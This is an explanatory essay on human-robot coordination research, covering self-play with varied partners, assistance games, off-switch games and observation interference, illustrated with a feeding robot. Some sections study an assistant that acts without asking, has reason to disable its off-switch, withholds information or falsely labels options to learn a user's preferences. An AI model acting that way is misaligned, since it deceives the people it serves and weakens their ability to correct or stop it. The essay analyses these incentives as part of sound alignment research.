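### A reward for every fixed behaviour

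Yu and colleagues prove that the model can represent any partner whose behaviour depends only on the current state. For any such policy, some private reward gives the game an equilibrium in which the partner follows it. With the definition above, this is easy to prove by setting the private reward to zero everywhere, because the partner then has no reason to deviate from any policy.

The published proof rules out this shortcut by adding a bonus for randomness, with weight α, to each player's return. A completely indifferent partner would then act at random. In the proof, the partner's policy is fixed, the robot plays its best response, and that robot is then treated as part of the partner's environment. With the bonus, the partner's best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the partner's expected return after that action. The probabilities therefore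 determine how much better one action is than another. If a cook reaches for tomatoes 80 per cent of the time and onions 20 per cent, and α is 1, the expected return from reaching for tomatoes must be higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

The person's action probabilities don't determine the level of the private rewards. In the proof, we can assign any number b(s) to the most likely action in each state and then solve for the other rewards, so infinitely many private rewards lead to the same behaviour. While the robot's policy is fixed, these rewards differ only by potential-based shaping. If that policy changes, the shaping terms no longer cancel, so two rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well can imply different preferences among other robots.

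The model is general enough to produce varied partners, but this generality also means that a partner's behaviour reveals little about what they value. In the extreme case, a user who can't move has only one available policy, which is consistent with every private reward, including those of users A and B.

People also change their behaviour during a game. The result does not cover someone who tries tomatoes twice and then gives up, unless the state includes the history of the game.

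A companion theorem about training shows that for any mix of people with fixed policies, there is a distribution over private rewards such that a robot that does best with the resulting partners comes as close as desired to the best possible task score with the real people. The proof constructs this distribution from the real mix of people, which nobody knows, so it doesn't provide a way to find the distribution in practice.

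### Training with invented preferences

In practice, Yu and colleagues search a much smaller set of private rewards, the weighted sums of game events. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), has five steps:

1. Draw random weights for the events. In Distant Tomato, placing a tomato in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and the game score has a weight of 0 or 1, so on average half of the partners ignore the score. Some partners earn 10 for adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless.
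2. For each of 36 sets of weights, train a partner on its private reward together with a robot on the task reward, which approximates an equilibrium.
3. Count how often each partner triggers each event, and keep 18 partners whose counts differ widely.
4. Add 18 partners trained to maximise the game score.
5. Train a new robot on the task reward with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36. Its network has a memory, so it can use the partner's earlier moves to work out what they are doing.

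Yu and colleagues conclude that near-duplicate partners harm training. When they skipped the third step and kept all 54 partners, the robot's score with simulated people in a kitchen called Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139. But training with only the 36 biased partners, duplicates included, gave a score of about 158. Adding the 18 score-maximising partners therefore lowered the score, which duplicates alone can't explain.

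### Scripted partners and 60 volunteers

HSP's lead was largest in Distant Tomato with a scripted partner that only places tomatoes in pots. HSP scored 277.9 on average, or about 14 soups, while FCP and two related methods, MEP and TrajDiv, scored between 15.6 and 23.3, or about one soup. MEP and TrajDiv encourage the partners in the pool to behave differently from one another, but those partners all still maximise the game score. The gaps were much smaller with other scripted partners. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, for example, HSP scored 376.8 with a partner that only places onions, and the other methods scored between 323.6 and 334.8.

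The scripted tomato cook was not in the training pool, but its preference was on the designers' list of events. In the last stage of training for Distant Tomato, the designers also gave the robot a bonus of 10 for picking up a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and had room for more, provided that the partner wasn't already carrying one. The bonus shrank during training, but only by half. The other methods apparently had the same bonus, but partners who make only onion soup give a robot few chances to earn it. The result is good evidence that a robot should meet tomato cooks during training, but weaker evidence that the game score alone would have taught the robot to help them.

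In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler reason why AI players fail with new partners in Overcooked. They added states that unknown partners might produce to the training, and concluded that most failures come from unfamiliar states rather than from difficulty coordinating. If this also applies to Distant Tomato, private rewards may help mainly because they produce states such as a pot half full of tomatoes. Gessler and colleagues consider the original game unsuitable for testing cooperation with new partners.

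Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Over 90 per cent had never played the game. In the first stage, they played freely with the four AI players and ranked them by how helpful they were. In the second, each volunteer played 24 games and tried to score as highly as possible. These are the average scores in the second stage:

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
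|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP had a clear lead in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit it was better at passing onions across a central counter, which yielded about one more soup per game than with MEP. In Many Orders it used a middle pot that the other AI players mostly neglected. In the first stage, volunteers preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in their own test with human players in *ZSC-Eval*. HSP came first of five methods in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring.

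Volunteers in Distant Tomato generally agreed that HSP was the best partner, yet its average score there was the lowest of the four. The differences are small compared with the variation between games, so the order may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that a robot that goes along with a slower recipe scores fewer points. HSP correctly added an ingredient to a pot that already contained tomatoes 1.41 times per game, and the other AI players never did. Yu and colleagues call human feedback "the fundamental metric" because a person with a bias may play a low-scoring strategy, but they trained the robot on the score.

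### Bias in a game, preference in a home

Yu and colleagues call a partner's departure from the task reward a bias, and their robot succeeds if it scores well on the task despite that bias. This makes sense in a game whose players are supposed to score points. But an assistive robot, like the robot in an assistance game, is judged by the person's own reward.

The same action is often best by both standards. If the tomato-loving cook in the example always uses tomatoes, the robot should use them too. This raises the task reward from 1 to 14 and the cook's private reward from 1 to 19.

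Suppose that the cook gives in whenever the pot already contains an onion, because adding a tomato would spoil the soup. A robot that quickly puts an onion in each pot makes 17 soups instead of 14, but the cook's private reward falls from 19 to 17. The robot should therefore start with an onion if it is judged by the task, but fetch a tomato if it is judged by the cook's private reward. A robot trained with HSP could learn either habit, depending on whether the partners in HSP's pool give in.

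A robot trained this way takes a preference into account only as far as it affects the task. In the earlier example of a quick or gentle feeding robot, the person sat back when the robot was quick. A robot that trained with this person would get a task score of 7 for being quick and 9 for being gentle, so it would learn to be gentle. If the person couldn't sit back, the scores would be 10 and 9, and the robot would learn to be quick. The person's reward would then be 4 instead of 9. The less a person can resist or withdraw, the less this training protects them, which is a serious drawback for a robot that feeds people with paralysis.

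Engineers could keep the varied partners and score the robot by each partner's own reward. Because the engineers choose those rewards, they can use them in training without showing them to the robot. Assistax comes close to this, although its robot can see the preferences. In the shared reward that Hinckeldey and colleagues use, preferences account for up to 1,880 of the 6,580 points theoretically available in feeding, and for half of the 2,000 in scratching.

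Changing the standard also makes the invented rewards matter more. A private reward used only to prepare a robot for tomato cooks just has to produce a partner who cooks tomatoes. If the reward also defines success, it has to weight tomatoes correctly against everything else, and many rewards that produce the same cook differ in that weight.

### Newer ways to vary the partners

Wang and colleagues use private rewards to create partners for testing. They add the game score to each private reward so that partners don't sabotage the task, and they limit how many events the private reward can include. They acknowledge that designers have to choose the events carefully and that the resulting partners may not represent real partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a more systematic set. It defines nine preferences in three categories, and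 each preference can encourage or discourage a behaviour. Each combination within a category defines one partner, giving 24 in total. The paper's experiments with people use these partners because earlier work had found that they cover more strategies than MEP or FCP partners.

A robot trained with a varied pool of partners may still not adapt to each one. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single policy trained with every partner may settle on a compromise that works tolerably with all of them. They illustrate this with a signalling game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter, and the other guesses the number. Each pair develops its own code. As the pool of senders grew, a single guesser trained with all of them fell behind a method that inferred which code the sender was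 using. For Overcooked, Ni and colleagues created partners with random additions to the reward, grouped those that played well together, and trained one specialist for each group. The robot predicts the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and uses the prediction to choose a specialist, which worked better than a single policy.

A simulated partner's private reward can also be misspecified, so that the partner does not behave as its designers intended. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different styles of play, then compared two ways of turning the descriptions into partners. The model either wrote a reward function from which the partner learned or wrote the partner's behaviour directly as code. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well partners followed their descriptions, the coded partners averaged 0.66 and those trained on rewards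 averaged 0.43. Robots trained with the coded partners also earned more reward in all four test environments. Teiletche and colleagues tested the robots only with scripted partners, and measured success by the team's shared reward.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, but all the partners maximise the same shared reward. In a test with 73 human participants, its AI player scored higher than five other methods in two kitchens not used in its training. HSP was not among the five. The two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, serve only onion soup, so no participant could ask for tomatoes.

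## Assistance games: the human reward as a hidden parameter

Training with varied partners can teach a robot to work around a person's preferences without giving it any reason to serve them. In an assistance game, both players instead maximise the human reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In the feeding example, θ is the pair of spill and force weights, and the robot starts with a belief about whether it is feeding A, B or C. The rewards r_H and r_R are now the same. The robot may still choose the wrong motion because it is uncertain about θ, but it can reduce that uncertainty by watching the person or asking them.

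In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its belief about that reward changes. This differs from learning the person's reward and adopting it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is at least roughly optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in this way that a person wants coffee in the morning. If the robot adopted that reward, it would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the person.

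### The players and the order of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and A_H and A_R are the actions available to the person and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the shared reward. P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Play goes as follows:

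1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. Both players see the state, but only the person sees θ.
2. The person and the robot choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each sees what the other did, and both earn R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
4. The state changes according to T, and play returns to step 2.

The robot earns the reward but doesn't observe it. If it did, a single Fast spoonful would reveal whether the user is A, B or C, because the reward would be 4 for A, 9.5 for B and 8.1 for C.

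Both players know P₀, and θ stays the same throughout. A fixed θ can still describe a person who minds spills more in a restaurant than at home, because the state can include the setting and θ can contain a set of weights for each setting.

### One spoonful for an unknown user

Suppose the robot considers A, B and C equally likely. The expected human reward is then (4 + 9.5 + 8.1) / 3 = 7.2 for Fast, 8.03 for Steady and 8 for Slow, so the robot chooses Steady. Its regret is 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, or 0.57 on average. The robot with only the task reward always chose Fast and had an average regret of 1.4. The new objective therefore lowers average regret before the robot has learned anything, although it leaves B worse off.

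If the robot knew the user, it could give each one their favourite motion, for an average of (8 + 9.5 + 8.3) / 3 = 8.6. A question that identifies the user is therefore worth asking if it costs the person less than 8.6 − 8.03, or about 0.57 points. In general,

value of asking = E[highest reward given the answer] − highest expected reward without asking

A simpler question can be worth almost as much:

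| What the robot finds out | What it then does | Average reward | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steady for everyone | 8.03 | 0 |
| Whether the user is A | Slow for A, Fast for the others | 8.53 | 0.50 |
| Whether the user is B | Fast for B, Slow for the others | 8.50 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user is C | Steady for C, Slow for the others | 8.10 | 0.07 |
| Exactly who the user is | Each user's favourite | 8.60 | 0.57 |

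If the robot can ask only yes-or-no questions and each one reduces the reward by 0.2, it should ask whether the user is A, perhaps by asking if they strongly dislike spills. If the answer is no, telling B and C apart would raise the expected reward by only 0.1, so the robot should stop asking and use Fast. The penalty matters less if the answer applies to a whole meal. Over 30 spoonfuls, with no discounting, knowing which user it is feeding raises the robot's expected total reward by 17 points.

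None of this requires a separate reward for curiosity. A robot that can't learn anything more about θ can ignore its uncertainty and maximise the average reward. Here that means using the average weights, 0.87 for spills and 0.1 for force, which give the same scores of 7.2, 8.03 and 8. Uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only when the robot can learn more about θ before it acts, or when its present action influences what it will learn.

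### Why the robot's belief is enough

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, since the players share a reward but have different information. Finding the best pair of policies for a general Dec-POMDP is hard because each player has private observations and may need to consider what the other has seen, what the other believes about them, and so on. The known algorithms can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

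In an assistance game the only private information is θ, which the person learns in full at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a decision rule for the person, which lists the person's action for each possible θ. The person then follows the rule for their own θ. For example, the rule might be that A keeps their mouth almost closed while B and C open theirs wide.

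The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same expected return. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief about the hidden state, and here the robot already knows s. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, apart from the person's own knowledge of θ. The robot updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

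new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(a_H | s, old belief, θ)

Under the rule above, a wide-open mouth rules out A and leaves B and C equally likely. The robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief, but it does need the rule, because the same signal would indicate A if the rule were reversed.

The reduction makes the problem much smaller, but it is still hard. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) counts the coordinator's choices as |A_R| × |A_H|^|Θ|. With three motions, three ways for the person to hold their mouth and three possible users, there are 3 × 3³ = 81 choices, and with ten possible users there are 177,147. For games that the same two players repeat many times, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give efficient algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, with a guarantee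 that approaches about 63 per cent of the best joint performance. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

### A person with a fixed policy

An earlier model also has an assistant that doesn't know what the person wants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, define a hidden-goal MDP as

⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩

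G is a finite set of goals, such as the dishes someone might cook. A and A′ are the sets of actions available to the person and the assistant, who take turns. I_S and I_G are the probability distributions over starting states and goals. As in an assistance game, the reward is the person's, and the assistant can observe everything except the goal.

The important difference is that the problem's description includes the person's policy, π. This policy gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one. The robot predicts the person's actions in much the same way as it predicts physical events, such as a spoon falling. This suits people who act from habit, but a person with a fixed policy can't choose to act differently when the robot is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a player in the game to model the person's incentive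 to teach the robot.

Planning remains computationally hard even when the person's policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that planning for a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, which means that no efficient solution is known. The proof relies on cases where the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and such cases are unusual in practice.

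Fern and colleagues therefore also study a restricted version, in which the person does reasonably well alone, accepts any useful help, and is never worse off for having an assistant. Under these restrictions, a simple short-sighted assistant has a regret no greater than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. The restrictions seem sensible for the file-browsing software they tested, but someone who can't lift a spoon doesn't do well alone, and a robot arm can make a meal worse.

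### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show the value of teaching. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person acts once, making two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then acts once, alone, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

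Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. They would make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth the same. Making the best choice in isolation like this is called an expert demonstration. If the robot expects an expert demonstration and sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

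A person who knows this is really choosing between three totals:

| Person makes | Robot makes | Total value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is better than two staples if 51 > 92(1 − θ), so the lower bound comes from

92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

The upper bound is the mirror image:

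92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At θ = 0.49, one of each is worth 1 point and two staples are worth 1.02, so the person initially gives up 0.02 points, but the robot then produces 50 points of value instead of 45.9. This behaviour gives the robot no reason to change its responses. When the person makes two staples, the average θ is now about 0.22, so the robot's best response is still to make 90 staples. When the person makes one of each, the average is still 0.5.

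This proves that an expert demonstration isn't always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects one. The benefit here is small, however, because teaching changes the person's choice only in a narrow range of θ. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

The benefit of teaching can be much larger when there is more to convey. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others, while a teaching demonstrator visited more than one. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reports that teaching reduced the robot's regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The demonstrator was a program that was given the robot's learning method, which few people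 know.

### Hints and conventions

A robot that expects to be taught can draw conclusions that a robot using ordinary IRL can't. In a cooking example from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The person starts by preparing bread. Both recipes need bread, so a robot that thinks the person is ignoring it can't tell which one they want. But a person who wanted soup and hoped to make that clear would have started with tomatoes. A robot that takes this into account concludes that they want a sandwich. Researchers call the person's behaviour pedagogic and the robot's interpretation pragmatic.

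Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that without such reasoning a person may be unable to correct a robot in time. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two block structures. At one point the first structure needs the next block at the side, while the second could take it either at the side or on top. A person who ignored the robot would always choose the side for the first structure, and half the time for the second. If the robot's belief in the first structure is b and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

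2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.3, the new belief is only 0.46, so the robot completes the second structure. A block on top would lead it to do the same. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the first structure therefore has no move that prevents the wrong result, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second structure would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side to mean the first structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for an optimal solution in games where every goal has an action that can single it out in this way.

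Other researchers have objected that pragmatic robots depend too heavily on whether the person is trying to teach. If a cook who wants soup always starts with the bread, the robot would take the bread as a signal and make a sandwich. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong. This seems right for someone who has learned which action produces which response, but the extra control is less useful to a newcomer who hasn't.

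Conventions complicate assistance games in general. An almost closed mouth could mean "slow down" or "hurry up", and either works if both players use the same one. Hadfield-Menell proves that two players can also settle on policies that are best responses to each other but worse for both than another pair. They could achieve the optimal pair if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ, but engineers can program only the robot's half of such an agreement.

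### Asking, waiting and accepting a stop

In an assistance game, the robot uses a single policy to learn about the reward and act on it, whereas many other methods first learn a reward and then optimise it. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, Shah and others argued in 2020 that the combined approach is better because teaching and active learning emerge from it without anyone having to program them. The cooking robot can start on the meat before it knows the recipe, since both recipes need it. The feeding robot that can ask only yes-or-no questions asks whether its user is A and then stops asking, because a more exact estimate of the weights wouldn't be worth a second question. A robot that had to learn the reward first would need some other rule for deciding when it had learned enough.

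The same reasoning can lead a robot to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U although the robot doesn't. The robot can act in a way that the person can't prevent, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so

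gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a feeding robot is 80 per cent sure that the person wants another bite. A wanted bite is worth 5 points and an unwanted one −10. Giving the bite straight away has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the person to accept or decline is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the person declines an unwanted bite and no points are lost.

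The benefit depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence. If the robot believed that the person agreed to 80 per cent of bites at random, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the robot would do better to go ahead.

The value of waiting also depends on how often the person makes mistakes. If they give the wrong response with probability e, waiting is worth 4 − 6e, which is better than going ahead only if e is below 1/3. If the robot knows its user well enough to be 98 per cent sure that they want the bite, going ahead is worth 4.7. Waiting is worth 4.9 if the user never makes mistakes, but only about 4.65 if they make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, in which case the robot should go ahead without waiting.

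Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is the slope of π, which is high when the person's decisions depend closely on U. A correction occurs when the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is uncertain about U and the person decides well, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

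Their example of a poor decision-maker is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have a red stop button. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. They are right about the adult's judgement, but the formula depends only on what the robot registers, so a tremor that sometimes presses the button would weaken the robot's incentive in the same way as poor judgement.

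Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would strengthen the incentive but make the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The original game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues note that the main results depend on this. In the feeding example, waiting is worthwhile at first if the user loses less than 2 points per bite from the delay. Once the robot is 98 per cent sure, that limit falls to 0.2 points. The robot's only source of information in the original game is the person's decision. If it had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

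*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the game more precise by representing the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which picks U at random before play begins. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this version unrealistically treats an irrational person as one who minimises their own utility, and that the robot never learns the person's preferences. In their own version, the person first states preferences between options, and the robot learns from them. They prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about the person's utility, which a neural network that outputs a single estimate does not do.

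Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, which a weighted sum of rewards can't express. For a feeding robot, this looks safer than relying on the incentive to wait, because that incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, even when that confidence is unjustified.

### When neither player sees everything

So far the person has known everything that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old or the new version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these values:

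| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. This gives an expected value of 1. The assistant can raise that to 1.75 by running old code immediately, since the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and asking only about new code. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

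Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the person without loss if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Giving the person only some of the missing information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often. A feeding robot with a wrist camera may well know things that a user who can't look down does not, so it should report what it sees before asking for permission.

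*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a probability for each pair of observations. The person still knows θ but may not know the state. Without the special structure that allowed the reduction to |S| × |Θ| hidden states, finding the best policies is again as hard as for any two-player Dec-POMDP.

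An assistant in such a game may have a reason to hide information from the person it serves. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information. In one example, a person picks from a list of ten software versions. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. The best assistant removes the incompatible ones. Similarly, a feeding robot might leave food that is too hot off an on-screen menu.

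Considered as a single action, hiding entries removes information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shorter list that everything on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. The assistant also doesn't need to take individual actions that interfere if it has no private information or can tell the person everything it knows without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this last condition often holds, since messages take effort to read and people may misunderstand them.

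An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person wants. Suppose it needs to know whether someone prefers soup or salad, but only two soups are available. If it falsely labels one as salad, the person's choice reveals the preference. Emmons and colleagues prove, with a similar example about computers, that the best assistant may do this when people pick what they like best from what they see. The incentive disappears if people can tell the assistant their preferences directly, which is a strong argument for giving users an easy way to do so.

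Human error can give the assistant another reason to withhold information. In another example, one option is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full description or a summary that says only which option is better. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, they compare an expected value of 4 with 0, choose correctly 98 per cent of the time and get 3.93 on average. With the full description, they choose correctly only 73 per cent of the time when the better option is worth 1, and their average falls to 3.86. The best assistant therefore shows the summary. But this result depends on a specific model of human error, and an assistant with a wrong model could withhold information that the person would have used well.

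### What the players must already know

The robot can interpret what a person does only if it knows how their actions depend on θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) regard an accurate model of the person as essential in *AssistanceZero*, and warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may perform badly with them. The theory also assumes that the person knows θ, although someone who has never eaten with a robot's help may not know how much they would mind a spill. To teach the robot well, the person also needs to know what it currently believes, which is hard to tell from watching a robot arm.

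The prior has to be right too. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its user is A, when in fact all three users are equally common. It calculates that identifying the user would raise the expected reward by only 0.09, so it won't ask a question that lowers the reward by 0.2. It uses Slow for everyone and gets an average reward of 8, when asking would have given 8.6 − 0.2 = 8.4.

The consequences are worse if the prior leaves someone out. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so a user who starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever they do. For example, a user D with a sore mouth might have a spill weight of 0.1 and a force weight of 3. Fast is then worth 3.7 to D, Steady 5.9 and Slow 8. A robot whose prior includes only A, B and C asks whether the user strongly dislikes spills. D truthfully answers no, so the robot switches from Steady to Fast and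 D loses 2.2 points on every spoonful.

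## Computing assistance policies and testing them

Even when a robot has the right prior, someone still has to compute its policy. In an ordinary POMDP, each observation has a fixed probability. If a camera misjudges the distance to a cup one time in twenty, that error rate doesn't depend on what the robot intends to do next. In an assistance game, the robot's most useful observations are the person's actions, and a person who wants help chooses those actions based on how they expect the robot to respond. The robot's response depends on its belief about θ. That belief depends on how likely A, B and C each were to act as the person did, which depends on the response they expected.

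A planner therefore can't interpret a user's nearly closed mouth without knowing what every possible user would do. The imaginary coordinator avoids this circularity by trying every rule the person could follow, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible users.

### A faster update

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this search. Their method relies on the person knowing θ. Once the planner has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate the value of each action to each possible user and pick that user's best one, so it doesn't need to try the others.

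A plan σ consists of the robot's next action a_R and a further plan v(a_H) for each thing the person might do. If the state s includes θ, the value of the plan is

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × V_v(a_H)(s′)

where the sum is over next states s′. The maximum over a_H replaces the list of rules.

Suppose the feeding robot observes whether the person's mouth is wide open, half open or nearly closed, and then picks a motion. There are 3³ = 27 plans for the robot and 27 rules for the person, so the coordinator must compare 729 combinations. The new update compares only the robot's 27 plans. One plan uses Fast for a wide-open mouth, Steady for a half-open one and Slow for a nearly closed one. B would then open wide, C halfway and A hardly at all, for an average reward of 8.6. With ten possible users instead of three, the new update would reduce the number of combinations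 by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Malik and colleagues prove that the update still finds the best policy. Solving a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes took 0.11 seconds with the update and 395 seconds with the standard method. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The update also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how much each action is worth to them.

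In the solutions, the person's actions subtly taught the robot what they wanted. In a version of the sandwich-or-soup game, a person who wanted soup again started with tomatoes, but one who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might have misled the robot. Person-robot pairs that followed these solutions always made the right dish, whereas pairs in which the person ignored the robot failed up to half the time.

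A feeding robot would have trouble with a signal like that, because a user who does nothing may be chewing or tired. The benefit also depends on whether the person teaches. Averaged over several robots, people who taught got the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time. Those who didn't teach got it about 70 per cent of the time if they chose perfectly and 40 per cent if they made mistakes. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, but they call this evidence very preliminary.

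### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

Engineers who work with real robot arms have mostly used a cruder approximation. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat a person steering an arm with a joystick as part of a POMDP in which the goal is hidden. The robot acts as if it will learn the goal immediately after its next action, so the value of an action is just an average:

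Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) × Q(a; θ)

Here b(θ) is the robot's belief in goal θ, and Q(a; θ) is the value of taking action a and then acting with full knowledge of θ.

The shortcut ignores the value of information. Suppose the feeding robot can ask who its user is, at a loss of 0.2 points, or wait for a moment, at a loss of 0.1. The shortcut assumes the robot will know the user afterwards in either case, so it values asking at 8.4 and waiting at 8.5. The robot therefore waits, even if waiting reveals nothing. This matters less when the person uses a joystick, because their steering keeps providing information. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes it as an advantage that the robot never opposes the user just to learn something.

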